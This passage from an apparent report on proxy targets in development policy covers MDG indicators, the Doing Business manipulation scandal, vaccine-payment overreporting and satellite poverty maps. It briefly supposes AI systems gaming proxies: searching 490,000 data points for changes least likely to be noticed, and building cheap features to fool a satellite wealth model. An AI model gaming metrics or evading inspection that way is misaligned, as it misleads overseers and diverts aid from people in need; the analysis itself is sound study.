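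| Enrolment (the proxy) | Learning | Safety | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 49 | 15.4 |
| 28 | 36 | 36 | 17.3 |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 17.1 |
| 68 | 16 | 16 | 16.2 |
| 82 | 9 | 9 | 15.1 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

Pursuing the target helps at first because enrolment is too low. True value peaks when enrolment is about 33, and by 82 it is lower than at the start, although the proxy has improved at every step. Evaluators in the early years would have judged the target a success.

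If the target also includes learning, with the same square roots, the ministry chooses 50 units of enrolment, 50 of learning and none of safety. The true value is then 14.1, better than 10.0 but still below the starting point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that forbidding the system to change the omitted attributes would make every gain in the proxy a real gain. In the example, this rule would protect learning and safety but leave enrolment at 2, because there are no spare resources. The rule is also hard to enforce, since the system would have to avoid affecting things that nobody has listed.

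They also support changing the proxy regularly so that it always contains the attributes where extra resources do the most good. The ministry would pursue enrolment until another unit was worth no more than a unit of learning or safety, and then stop. Their guarantee of improvement holds only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how often people check on it, and lets people change its objective. If it might waste resources, only switching it off immediately is safe in the worst case. With both restrictions, the model reaches the best possible state.

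Updating the proxy requires information about what it omits. The UN kept most of its targets fixed until 2015, and few poor countries had the comparable data on learning that could have prompted a change.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that a proxy that includes the right goal can still fail badly if it also gives even slight credit for a step on the way there. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points and the system then needs about 1,000 steps to reach it again, for an average of 0.1 points per step. If the proxy also gives 5 points for every step spent at an intermediate stage, the system scores best by staying at that stage permanently. Similarly, an agency that received a little credit each year for every enrolled child, and much more once the child could read, might earn the most credit by keeping children enrolled indefinitely.

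### Who writes the list

An optimizer may sacrifice whatever a list omits, so the choice of list matters. Nussbaum proposes ten central capabilities: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She argues that a just society must bring everyone up to a threshold on each, and that a surplus of one can't make up for a shortfall in another. The list is open to revision, but she wants it definite enough to guide constitutions. The MDGs covered life and health fairly well, but had nothing on play and little on political control beyond women's share of seats in parliament.

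Sen declined to endorse a list of this kind. In *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (2004), he accepted that people need lists for particular purposes but objected to theorists fixing one list without public discussion. A study of famine needs a different list from a study of loneliness in rich countries, and public debate can change what people think belongs on a list.

The philosopher and economist Ingrid Robeyns offered a procedure instead. In *Sen's Capability Approach and Gender Inequality* (2003), she asked anyone drawing up a list of capabilities to state it openly, justify how they arrived at it, fit it to the context and leave out nothing important. They should first write an ideal list, ignoring limits on data and political feasibility, and then a practical one. Her own list for studying gender inequality in Western societies has 14 entries, including unpaid care and control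 over one's time.

Nussbaum's thresholds would stop an optimizer from trading one listed capability against another, but it could still sacrifice anything unlisted. Sen leaves the list open to debate, which makes it easier to update the proxy, provided the optimizer waits for that debate. But someone can still choose a list, and the choice of MDGs depended heavily on which data were available. Malcolm Langford, who contributed to the Power of Numbers studies, warned against excluding goals for lack of statistics, since neglected issues are often the ones on which nobody has collected data. Robeyns's procedure seems the best protection because comparing its ideal list with its practical one shows exactly what the practical one leaves out.

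### Counting more in 2026

*Counting What Counts* (2026), from the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, is the latest official attempt to widen the list. It proposes 31 indicators to complement gross domestic product. Nearly half come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the much longer list that replaced the MDGs in 2015. The others include loneliness and confidence in the civil service. The proposal is a dashboard for now because the group could not agree on a headline index.

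The group would measure education by the share of children and young people who reach a minimum level in reading and mathematics. This corrects the best-known fault of the MDGs, but enrolment is no longer on the list, and the standard version of this indicator covers only children in school. If 80 of a district's 100 children are in school and 40 of them can read, the proficiency rate is 50 per cent. If the schools then push out 30 pupils who can't read, the rate rises to 80 per cent. Learning poverty would be the safer target because it also counts children who are out of school, so it stays at 60 per cent.

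The 31 indicators cover discrimination and violence against women, but they again leave out political freedoms such as elections and free media. Many of the people the group consulted had cautioned against politically sensitive indicators. The group also argues that statistics can't adequately capture violations such as torture, and it wants legal commitments and institutional safeguards to accompany the indicators.

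These gaps would matter more if the dashboard became a target. The group wants governments to use it when approving budgets and international lenders when allocating cheap loans. Zakaria Zoundi, of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, notes that Brunei already aims to rank in the top ten countries by 2035 on a quality-of-life measure based on the HDI. He also warns that a list meant to satisfy everyone could overwhelm its users, especially in poor countries with weak statistical systems. The UN Secretary-General had set a limit of 10 to 20 indicators.

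The Nature Relationship Index, one of UNDP's new companions to the HDI, covers 152 countries and territories. It assesses whether nature is accessible, respected and safeguarded, according to Xinhua's *Global human development progress hits historic low* (2026). It comes closer than the HDI to measuring Nussbaum's capability of living with other species. Countries with low human development average 0.62 and those with very high human development 0.61, while countries in the middle category score lowest. The two averages are similar for different reasons. People in poorer countries tend to live closer to nature and their economies do less damage to it, while richer countries emit more per person but tend to have more open public space in cities and stronger protection of habitats. A government that looked only at the total could miss whether a gain came from cutting emissions or from opening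 parks.

Longer lists reduce the damage from ordinary omissions. In the three-attribute example, optimizing one attribute achieves 58 per cent of the best possible value, and optimizing two achieves 82 per cent. With 31 equally important attributes and one missing, the figure would be 98 per cent. But this assumes that the missing attribute has zero value at its worst level. If the worst level is torture or the loss of all political freedom, the harm from a single omission can outweigh the benefit from everything on the list.

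The last items to be added are also likely to be the hardest to measure, or the ones governments least want measured. For these, a firm prohibition is better than a 32nd indicator, because an optimizer can't offset a violation by doing well elsewhere. Someone independent still has to check that governments comply, and also has to check the figures they report.

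## The Doing Business rankings and vaccination payments: indicators gamed by governments

The best-documented case of officials tampering with a well-known index involves the World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a small or medium-sized company. The report did not measure capabilities, and a country could rank highly while many of its people had few options. Investigators read the Bank's internal emails and interviewed the staff who changed the numbers, so we know in unusual detail what they did and why.

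Governments had strong reasons to care about their rank. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) reports an experiment in which a country's rank affected how professional investors judged the opportunities there.

### Four countries' data

In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team reported irregularities in the data. The World Bank corrected the figures that December, then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the irregularities arose. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) draws on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The table combines its findings with the corrected ranks reported in Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings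 After Probe of Altered Data* (2020) and Scroll.in's *Ease of doing business*.

| Country and edition | What the team changed | Published rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | Starting a business, legal rights of lenders and borrowers, paying taxes | 78 | 85 |
| Saudi Arabia, 2020 | Legal rights, time needed to comply with value added tax | 62 | 63 |
| United Arab Emirates, 2020 | Time needed to comply with value added tax | 16 | 16 |
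| Azerbaijan, 2020 | Three reforms left uncounted | 34 | 28 |

Chinese officials had complained since May 2017 that their country's 78th-place ranking did not reflect their reforms. That October, the final draft ranked China 85th, because countries with similar ranks had improved more. The World Bank was then asking its member countries for more capital and expected China to play a key role. Aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the Doing Business team to add Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. The Bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, ruled this out for political reasons. She asked the team to try the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of a weighted average, but this would also have raised China's competitors.

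A small group of team leaders then looked for data points that were open to "reasonable question" and would cause the "least damage" elsewhere if changed. One was the score for a Chinese law on secured loans. Experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country had one like it, so the group could give China more credit without changing any other country's score. Three such changes returned China to 78th. According to Machen and colleagues, Georgieva thanked a senior manager for doing his "bit for multilateralism".

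In the Saudi case, an August 2019 draft list of the most improved countries ranked Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Simeon Djankov, who had helped found Doing Business and now oversaw it, told the team to find a way to move Jordan off the top. When a check confirmed Jordan's data, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. The team also adjusted the Emirates' figure to match, because the Emirates had a similar tax. Djankov attributed the idea of changing the ranking to two senior officials in the Bank's Middle East department, who denied it. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters the index covered, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that the advice would improve the country's results.

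Azerbaijan lost places because Djankov suspected its government of influencing the people who supplied the data. The team's audit confirmed most of the country's reforms, but on his instructions the team left out three, concerning electricity, contracts and trade, according to Report.az's *World Bank*. He also rushed through a new method for scoring minority shareholder protection after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Djankov maintained that both decisions made the report more accurate.

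Machen and colleagues do not accuse any government official of improper conduct. In all four cases, the organization that produced the index altered it. It did so in China's case to avoid angering the Chinese government, and in Azerbaijan's because it distrusted the government there. People often propose independent producers as a remedy for governments that misreport their own data, but in these cases the producer had interests too.

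Georgieva was head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by the time the findings came out. In a statement published by the IMF (2021), she disagreed "fundamentally with the findings and interpretations" about her role. Kim told the investigators that his staff might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it. The World Bank (2021) discontinued Doing Business on 16 September, the day of Georgieva's statement. MercoPress (2021) reported that in October the IMF's board reaffirmed its full confidence in her, concluding that its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role. There is still disagreement about her role, but not about whether the data were changed, since the Bank had already reversed the changes.

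### Four routes to a better rank

Suppose companies in some country wait 60 days for a building permit, and the government wants the index to record 30. The government can achieve this in four ways.

| Route | Example | Days recorded | Days companies wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Someone enters 30 in the database | 30 | 60 |
| Pressure on the method | The index stops counting the first 30 days | 30 | 60 |
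| Reform on paper only | A new law sets a 30-day limit that offices ignore | 30 | 60 |
| Real reform aimed at the scored item | Offices move staff to the one type of permit the index covers | 30 | 30 for that type, longer for others |

A few false data points can change a country's rank. The index used about 490,000 data points a year, and changing three of them moved China from 85th to 78th, because those ranks were only 0.8 points apart on a 100-point scale. The World Bank's *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020) states that of the 15 team members internal auditors interviewed, nine had felt pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had done so.

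The team required three people to review each set of figures. The share of sets that had not been fully reviewed before the Bank circulated the draft for comment fell from 37 per cent for the 2018 edition to 0.05 per cent for the 2020 edition. Yet five of the nine irregular changes that staff later reported had passed all three reviews. The reviews offered little protection because the reviewers ultimately answered to managers who wanted the changes. The team leaders had to look for defensible changes by hand, but an AI system with access to the database could search all 490,000 data points for changes that would raise a score with the least chance of anyone noticing.

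Pressure to change an index's method is harder to condemn, because correcting the index's faults requires changing its method. Doshi and colleagues describe how trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that Doing Business ignored the effects of deregulation on workers. The World Bank eventually removed the labour components. This probably improved the index, although the critics were also pressing for a change that would alter the rankings. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend updating a proxy regularly, but this creates more opportunities for such pressure.

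Changes in method can affect rankings more than real reform does, even when nobody intends them as favours. Paul Romer resigned as the Bank's chief economist in 2018 after questioning how method changes had affected Chile. Researchers then recalculated the rankings from 2006 to 2018 with a constant method and set of countries. According to the Oakland Institute's *Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, which reposted their analysis, Chile's position had moved because of changes in method, with almost no change in its laws or policies. Recalculating past ranks each time the method changes would make such effects visible. Announcing changes before anyone knows which countries will gain, the reverse of what happened in Azerbaijan's case, would also help.

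A government could improve its ranking by changing rules only on paper, because Doing Business recorded how long procedures should take for a company that follows every rule. In *How Business is Done and the 'Doing Business' Indicators*, Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2010) compared these official times with the waits that companies reported in the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys, for operating permits, construction permits and imports in more than 100 countries. In countries with several surveys, companies' waiting times were as likely to rise as to fall when the official number of days fell.

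A government may pass a law sincerely and fail to enforce it, so not all of that gap is gaming, but the index gave the same reward in either case. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* (2022) reports that Russia rose from 182nd to 26th for construction permits between the 2010 and 2020 editions, while some measures of constraints in business surveys got worse. In another country, which the report does not name, the government thoroughly streamlined its permits, but companies still had to meet an official who expected a bribe.

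There is good evidence that the ranking also prompted real reform. Doshi and colleagues found that governments cut the time and cost of starting a business faster once the Bank published ranks. By 2015, more than 50 countries had committees that used the indicators to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014, these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while the others made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places.

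The countries with committees also gained more from each reform, about 1.03 places against 0.55, as one would expect if they chose reforms for their effect on the ranking. The comparison cannot prove that the committees caused the difference, because governments already keen to rise may have been more likely to set up a committee, and the researchers had no record of when each committee began.

Reforms aimed at the scored items can be useful. The Bank's evaluators found several studies linking cheaper and simpler registration to more new companies. But governments direct their effort at what the index measures. For China, the index covered only Beijing and Shanghai, and the authorities concentrated their reforms there. India rose from 133rd to 63rd in ten years, but business groups and foreign investors told the evaluators that they had not felt the benefits. One complaint was that the reforms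 had missed bigger obstacles, such as access to land.

Useful reforms could also leave the score unchanged. Of 38 World Bank country strategies that included work related to Doing Business, 74 per cent achieved or mostly achieved their aims for that work, but the indicators also improved in only 45 per cent. A government that judged its programmes by the ranking would have dropped some of the successful ones.

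### Vaccinations and school places

Being protected from disease and being able to go to school are much closer to capabilities than the time it takes to get a permit. Some governments and schools have been paid based on their own figures for vaccination and schooling. In *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, Sandefur and Glassman (2015) compared such figures for African countries with household surveys, in which interviewers ask families directly.

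From 2000, the vaccine alliance Gavi paid governments 20 dollars for each additional child they reported as having received DTP3, the third dose of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The scheme did not pay for measles vaccination, so researchers could compare the two. If poor record-keeping alone explained the gap between official and survey figures, the gap should have changed in much the same way for both vaccines. The researchers concluded that the payments had pushed up the reported DTP3 rates. The Center for Global Development, a research organization in Washington, puts the overestimate at 5 per cent across 41 African countries.

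Because the scheme paid for increases in coverage, a 5 per cent error in a country's report could more than double its payment. Suppose a country has a million infants and its true coverage rises from 60 to 62 per cent. If its first report is accurate and its second is 5 per cent too high, it reports a rise from 60 to 65.1 per cent. At 20 dollars a child, the government receives 1.02 million dollars for 51,000 additional vaccinations, but only 20,000 of them took place, so more than 60 per cent of the money is for vaccinations that never happened.

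In primary education, the false figures began in schools. Sandefur and Glassman found that official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates after governments replaced school fees with a grant for each pupil. The Center for Global Development gives Kenya, which abolished primary school fees in 2003, as one of its examples. Because each registered pupil now brought in money, head teachers had a reason to add names, or at least to keep the names of children who had left. The education ministry then paid for pupils who weren't there and may have believed its own statistics. Some of the reported rise in African enrolment during the Millennium Development Goals could therefore not have happened.

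The two problems need different checks. A donor that suspects a ministry of misreporting needs data the ministry does not control, while a ministry misled by its schools could visit a random sample of them and count the children. Individuals can also change their reports or behavior to qualify for money, as a later section on Kenya describes.

Surveys also contain errors, because parents forget doses and lose vaccination cards. United Nations University researchers compared survey and official figures for Covid-19 vaccination and investigated survey errors as well. Their survey figures covered each household's main respondent, who was not chosen at random, while the official rates covered all adults. A gap between the two figures does not by itself show which one is wrong. The DTP3 finding is stronger because it depends on how the gap changed when money became available.

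### Business Ready and survey-based audits

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready in 2024. The first edition covered 50 economies, and the second, *Business Ready (B-READY) 2025* (2025), covered 101. The Bank planned to cover 164 economies by the end of 2026, according to AzRanking's *World Bank’s Business Ready 2025 Report highly rates Azerbaijan’s financial services*.

Its safeguards address the four routes unevenly. To guard against false data, the World Bank's *General Methodology* promises clear approval procedures, public access to the detailed data and replicable results. Outsiders could then catch arithmetic errors and compare individual entries with the law. They might still have missed the change to China's score for secured loans, because some experts would have defended the new value. To catch it, they would have needed to see the earlier value and the reason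 for the change. Machen and colleagues also recommended regular audits by people outside the team, and keeping the rankings within the team until the report was final, which would have kept China's draft rank from Kim's aides.

Business Ready guards against reforms that exist only on paper mainly by surveying companies as well as consulting experts. It also separately scores the quality of regulations, public services and how efficiently things work in practice. For financial services in Azerbaijan, these scores were 94.1, 89.8 and 77.5. An index of regulations alone would have reported only the first. The three scales are not strictly comparable, but if a government passed laws without enforcing them, its regulation score should rise relative to its efficiency score.

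The surveys do less to prevent targeted reform, since officials can still concentrate on whatever the questions cover. Officials might also pressure the companies that answer, as Djankov suspected Azerbaijan's government of doing. Better data also don't remove the Bank's conflict of interest if it sells advice to governments it also scores. Machen and colleagues warned that this could look like paying for a better rank. The Bank's evaluators heard the same worry from its staff, though not from the officials they interviewed in client countries.

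It is too early to say whether the safeguards work, and the lack of a scandal so far is only weak evidence that they do. The Bank published China's false rank in October 2017, and staff reported it 32 months later. At that pace, staff would not report a similar change in the 2025 edition, published on 29 December 2025, until August 2028.

Survey-based audits of vaccination payments have a more predictable limit, which is sample size. If true coverage is 60 per cent, a random survey of 1,000 children has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, more than the 2-point gain in the example above. Reducing the margin to 1 point requires surveying about 9,200 children, and more if interviewers visit whole villages to save on travel. If a donor paid for small yearly gains measured by small surveys, the payments would mostly depend on sampling error.

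Surveys are better at catching large exaggerations, and spot checks on clinics can deter smaller ones. A clinic that falsely reports 50 vaccinations at 20 dollars each gains 1,000 dollars. If inspectors visit one clinic in ten and always detect the fraud, the penalty must exceed 10,000 dollars to make cheating unprofitable on average. Few rural clinics could pay that without treating fewer patients, so it would be better to pay less per vaccination, inspect more often, or hold the staff responsible instead of the clinic.

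The Bank's evaluators advised it to use indicators like these alongside other evidence, and not as explicit objectives for reform projects. Dropping them as objectives would remove one incentive to game them. But a government can still turn any published ranking into a target, as Putin did when he aimed for 20th place without a Bank project requiring it.

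## Estimating poverty from satellite images and phone records: cash transfers in Togo

Surveys can reveal when a government misreports its figures, but they cost too much to run everywhere every year. Researchers have tried to fill the gaps with satellite images and phone records, which cover many places interviewers rarely reach and can't easily be altered by a ministry. In 2020, Togo used both to decide who would receive emergency cash. Similar methods now produce wealth maps of whole continents, and a government or an AI system could easily adopt such a map as its measure of progress.

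### How the models work

Smythe and Blumenstock (2022), in *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps*, describe the usual procedure, which has four steps.

1. Researchers survey a sample of households and give each a score for wealth or consumption.
2. They link each household or village to features of the satellite image of its area, such as colours, textures and brightness at night, or to features of its phone use, such as the number of people called.
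3. They train a model, adjusting it until the scores it calculates from the features come as close as possible to the survey scores.
4. They apply the model everywhere, including places that nobody surveyed.

In 2015, Joshua Blumenstock and two colleagues predicted the wealth of individual phone users from their call records. A year later, Neal Jean and colleagues estimated local wealth from satellite images by adapting an image model trained for another task. Both papers showed that such estimates were possible, and researchers have since mostly studied whether the estimates are good enough to decide who gets money.

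### Who received money in Togo

Togo's government launched a programme called Novissi in April 2020, after its lockdown stopped many people from working. Novissi paid recipients about 10 dollars every two weeks through their phones. It first paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, whom the government identified from the occupations listed in the voter register. The government then wanted to reach the rural poor, but it had no register of living standards, and its last census, from 2011, had not recorded wealth.

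Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped the government choose recipients. They used a satellite-based wealth map to identify the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. They then surveyed 8,915 phone users in these areas and trained a model to predict their living standards from hundreds of features of their phone use, including night-time calls, mobile data, payments and the places they called from. There was enough money for 29 per cent of the people who registered from the 100 cantons, and it went to those with the lowest predicted scores.

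The table shows each method's exclusion error, the share of the poorest 29 per cent of phone users that it would miss. The national column comes from a simulation using survey data from 2018–19.

| Who gets priority | 100 poorest cantons | Whole country |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score from phone records | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
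| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers, the original rule | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Fewest household possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Lowest score on a proxy means test | – | 37% |
| Random choice | 70% | 71% |

A proxy means test is a formula that estimates a household's consumption from a few facts about it. Togo could not use one in 2020 because it lacked the data for the whole population. Of the available methods, targeting by phone records worked best in the rural programme, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to reach. Nationally, it was only slightly better than choosing whole cantons.

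The rural figures are also less certain than they look. A phone survey couldn't measure consumption, so Aiken and colleagues counted people as poor if they scored low on a proxy means test, which explains about 48 per cent of the variation in consumption nationally. Much of the model's information was about location. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the test scores when it used only the places people called from, compared with 0.41 when it used all the data.

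The model also went out of date quickly. When the model and phone records were about 18 months old, the share of recipients who were actually poor fell by 10 to 14 per cent, nearly as much as it had risen from using phone records instead of geographic targeting.

### People without a phone

The percentages in the table exclude people without phones, who could not receive Novissi payments. In the 2018–19 survey, 65 per cent of people interviewed owned a phone. In rural areas, 71 per cent of men and 33 per cent of women did. People without phones also tend to be poorer. Households that gave the interviewers a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 in households that did not.

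Aiken and colleagues found that the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude poor women than poor men. But they tested this only on households whose phone numbers the researchers could match to phone records. The programme's phone requirement had already put women at a disadvantage.

Other requirements excluded more people. Applicants needed a voter card and had to type answers into a phone menu, which took four attempts on average. About 40 per cent of registered voters in the eligible cantons tried to register for the programme, and 72 per cent of those who tried succeeded, so only about 29 per cent of voters registered. Even a perfect model could not have helped the rest, because it could only score people who had registered. Of the registrations, 27 per cent came from SIM cards with no recent activity, probably because the cards were new or rarely used, so there was no data from which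 to calculate their scores.

### The Human Development Index on a grid

The newest maps cover more than wealth. In *Global high-resolution estimates of the UN Human Development Index*, Sherman, Proctor and colleagues (2026) estimated the HDI for 61,530 municipalities and 819,309 squares of roughly 10 by 10 kilometres. They had HDI figures for only 1,739 provinces, so they needed a way to learn from large areas and predict for small ones.

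They solved this with a linear model. They described each small tile of land by 4,000 features of its daytime image, plus measures of its lights at night, and averaged these over the people in each province. The model is then

HDI of an area = *β* · *X*,

where *X* is the area's list of average features and *β* is a list of weights, one for each feature. Averaging the tiles and then applying the weights gives the same result as applying the weights to each tile and then averaging. Weights estimated from provinces therefore also work for a municipality or a single square. Finally, the researchers shifted the local estimates so that their average in each province matched the known figure.

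The model explains 96 per cent of the variation between the world's provinces, but most of that comes from national HDI figures that the researchers already had. It explains 52 per cent of the variation within countries. When the researchers checked municipal estimates against census-based figures, the model explained 53 per cent of the variation within provinces in Indonesia, 29 per cent in Mexico and 20 per cent in Brazil.

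The satellite estimates are much more accurate for some components of the HDI than for others. Within countries, satellite images explain 56 per cent of the variation in income and 51 per cent in adults' years of schooling, but 27 per cent in children's expected schooling and only 5 per cent in life expectancy. The official formula gives health the same weight as income, but a map based on these estimates cannot, because it contains almost no information about local differences in health. UNDP, one of whose researchers is a co-author, presents the estimates as a complement to the official index, not a replacement.

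The map could still improve some decisions. In a simulated programme for the tenth of Mexicans with the lowest HDI, 32.3 per cent of them received help when it was targeted using provincial figures, and 43.7 per cent when it was targeted using municipal estimates. The exact gain depends on how much people are assumed to differ within each municipality. About half of the lowest-income countries have held no census in the past decade, so they may have no better data than the map.

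A government judged on progress would also need a map that detects change. Zheng, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring*, compared how well models estimated changes in household assets between censuses ten years apart. Several older models did little better than chance. Their own model, trained on full census data, explained 69 per cent of the variation in change in Malawi and 46 per cent in Mozambique. When trained on only 5 per cent of the earlier census, it explained about 30 per cent in both countries. A district could therefore score well or badly for reasons that have little to do with how its residents fared.

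### Why the poorest district looks richer than it is

Models of this kind tend to make cautious predictions. Pettersson, Jerzak and Daoud (2025), in *Debiasing Machine Learning Predictions for Causal Inference Without Additional Ground Truth Data*, give the example of a place that scores 80 on a wealth index, when the training data contain thousands of places scoring around 70 and only one like it. The model will predict something closer to 70, because this keeps its average error low. In the same way, it overestimates the wealth of very poor places. On average,

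prediction = *k* × true wealth + *m*,

where *k* is below 1. For survey locations across 30 African countries, with wealth on a scale from 0 to 100, *k* was about 0.79. If a model makes the best possible use of its images, *k* equals the share of variation it explains, so the shrinkage disappears only when the predictions are perfect.

Suppose a country has three equally populous districts with an average wealth of 30. If *k* is 0.79 and the average prediction is correct, *m* is 6.3. The government pays each district $1 million for every point it falls below 25.

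| District | True wealth | Predicted wealth | Payment due | Payment made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 10 | 14.2 | $15.0 million | $10.8 million |
| Centre | 22 | 23.7 | $3.0 million | $1.3 million |
| Coast | 58 | 52.1 | 0 | 0 |

The north loses 4.2 million dollars because it looks less poor than it is. If the government instead funded only districts below 12 points, the north would get nothing. If it funded only the poorest district, it would still choose the north, because this kind of shrinkage doesn't change the order of the districts.

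The simplest correction reverses the equation. Subtracting 6.3 from the north's prediction and dividing by 0.79 gives back the true value of 10. Researchers can estimate *k* and *m* from surveyed places left out of the training data. Pettersson and colleagues also tested a more flexible method, the Tweedie correction, which adjusts each prediction according to how common similar predictions are. In a simulation where they knew the true effects of aid, the uncorrected predictions captured only about 54 per cent of the effect on average. Either correction brought the estimate within 1 per cent of the truth. The gains on real data were smaller. The Tweedie correction raised the slope for local regions from 0.83 to 0.90 and cut the average error from 2.67 to 2.39 points.

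The linear correction divides by 0.79, which also makes the random errors 27 per cent larger. This matters little for an average over many villages, but it can make the estimate for a single village worse.

### Wide intervals and when to send a surveyor

Pettersson, Bailie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Point Predictions*, show how large the errors for single places can be. Their model explains 75 per cent of the variation in neighbourhood wealth across Africa, about as much as the best earlier models. They calculated a range for each neighbourhood wide enough to contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The typical range was 28.7 points wide on the 100-point wealth index. For an average neighbourhood, that range runs from homes with basic floors and few possessions to homes with televisions and refrigerators.

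With a poverty line at 20 points, the model's best estimates wrongly placed 20 per cent of the poor neighbourhoods above the line and 13 per cent of the others below it. The researchers therefore classified a neighbourhood only if the whole range around its estimate lay on one side of the line. They adjusted these ranges using the model's errors on surveyed neighbourhoods that had not been used to train it, measured separately for those above and below the line. This limited both kinds of error to 5 per cent, and the method still classified 69 per cent of neighbourhoods. Surveyors could visit the remaining 31 per cent.

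In simulations for 17 countries, an aid programme that combined the model with surveys in this way delivered more money per eligible recipient than surveying everyone or paying everyone. But the simulations set the total budget equal to the cost of surveying every neighbourhood, so a full survey would have left no money for transfers. The advantage over a full survey would shrink in a programme with a larger budget per neighbourhood.

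### Judging a map by the decisions it supports

In *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?*, Sahoo, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026) judge data by how much a government would have to spend to reach a goal. They estimate that cutting extreme poverty in Togo to 1 per cent would cost 24 per cent less with payments based on satellite images than with equal payments to everyone, but 18 per cent more than with payments based on a household questionnaire. The questionnaires would add about 16 million dollars in costs and save 272 million in payments. Asking households a few questions therefore seems worthwhile when there is time, but Togo did not have time in the spring of 2020.

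The goal also affects who gets the money. A programme that minimizes the number of poor people favours those just below the poverty line, as the Multidimensional Poverty Index favoured Rosa over Samuel. Sahoo and colleagues therefore prefer to minimize the poverty gap, the total amount by which people fall short of the line. In their estimates, minimizing the gap reduced the number of poor people at least as cheaply as minimizing that number directly.

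Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, used data from 2012 and 2013 for 13,985 local divisions in Sri Lanka. They tested how many of the poorest divisions a map would identify if a programme could cover only a quarter of all divisions. A model combining phone records and satellite data identified 83 per cent of the poorest quarter, compared with 45 per cent for a map of night-time lights alone.

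The model's accuracy varied widely within the country. When the researchers trained it without data from a province and tested it there, it found 94 per cent of the poorest quarter in the wealthy Western Province but only 46 per cent in the Northern Province, which had suffered most from the civil war. Errors were about 11 per cent larger in the third of divisions that differed most from their neighbours, including poor places surrounded by richer ones.

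The model was trained to predict an index of household assets. Only 17 of the 25 districts with the worst consumption poverty were also among the 25 poorest by that index, so even a model that predicted the index perfectly would have missed eight of them when selecting the 25 poorest districts.

### From a roof to a capability set

The gap between assets and consumption is one of several between a satellite image and what people are able to do. A model predicts a survey score from an image or a phone record, with the errors described above. The score covers things like floors, televisions and toilets, or spending estimated from them. It leaves out conversion factors, so Asha and Bram would get the same score if they lived under identical roofs. Like most of the measures discussed so far, it also describes an outcome and not the options people had, so a family that lives simply to save for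 a daughter's education looks the same in a satellite image as one with nothing to save.

These gaps may be acceptable for sending emergency aid. Most people in a village of thatched huts without electricity probably have few options, and a rough estimate that takes a month can be more useful than a good survey that takes two years. The gaps become more serious when somebody acts to raise the score.

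### When the map becomes the target

Paved roads and metal roofs usually appear where people are doing well, and the models rely on this. Sherman and colleagues found that places with more roads and buildings tend to have a higher predicted HDI. Zheng and colleagues found that their model's internal representation clearly separates roads and towns from the natural landscape. But the models learned these patterns when nobody was building roads or roofs to raise a model's prediction.

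Suppose an agency must raise the predicted wealth of a village and has 200,000 dollars. The figures below are invented.

| Project | Cost | Predicted wealth | Effect on residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal roofs for half the homes | $200,000 | +10 | drier homes |
| A paved road | $200,000 | +6 | easier travel |
| A nurse for ten years | $200,000 | 0 | fewer early deaths |
| Silver tarpaulins over half the homes | $10,000 | +10 | almost none |

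The agency would buy the tarpaulins if they looked like metal from above. An inspector on the ground would notice the tarpaulins but would record real metal roofs as progress, because roofing material is part of the wealth index on which researchers train many of these models. Even with perfect data on household assets, the agency would still choose the roofs over the nurse.

An AI system with a copy of the model could test thousands of arrangements of roofs, lamps and roads on a computer, then build whichever raised the score most per dollar. The published error rates would not account for this, because they hold only for neighbourhoods that resemble those the researchers used to measure the errors, and a village altered to raise its score does not resemble them.

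Using a map to distribute aid gives families a reason to look poor, whereas a mayor whose budget depends on progress wants the town to look rich. Few families can change how their village looks from space, but they can change how they use their phones, as the Kenyan experiment in the next section shows. Aiken and colleagues thought this could become a problem if a programme repeatedly chose people by their phone spending alone.

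An agency could avoid much of the trouble by using the map only to decide where to send surveyors, and by rewarding progress only when surveys of randomly chosen villages confirm it. Those surveys would have to ask about health, learning and what people are able to do, because a new roof would also raise a score based on assets. But money for household surveys is shrinking. Pettersson and colleagues note that the United States, which funded the main survey programme used to train these models in Africa, has cut its aid budget, and they think new rounds are unlikely. Without new surveys, nobody could check whether people's lives had improved when the map's scores rose.

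## A field experiment in Kenya on decision rules that people try to game

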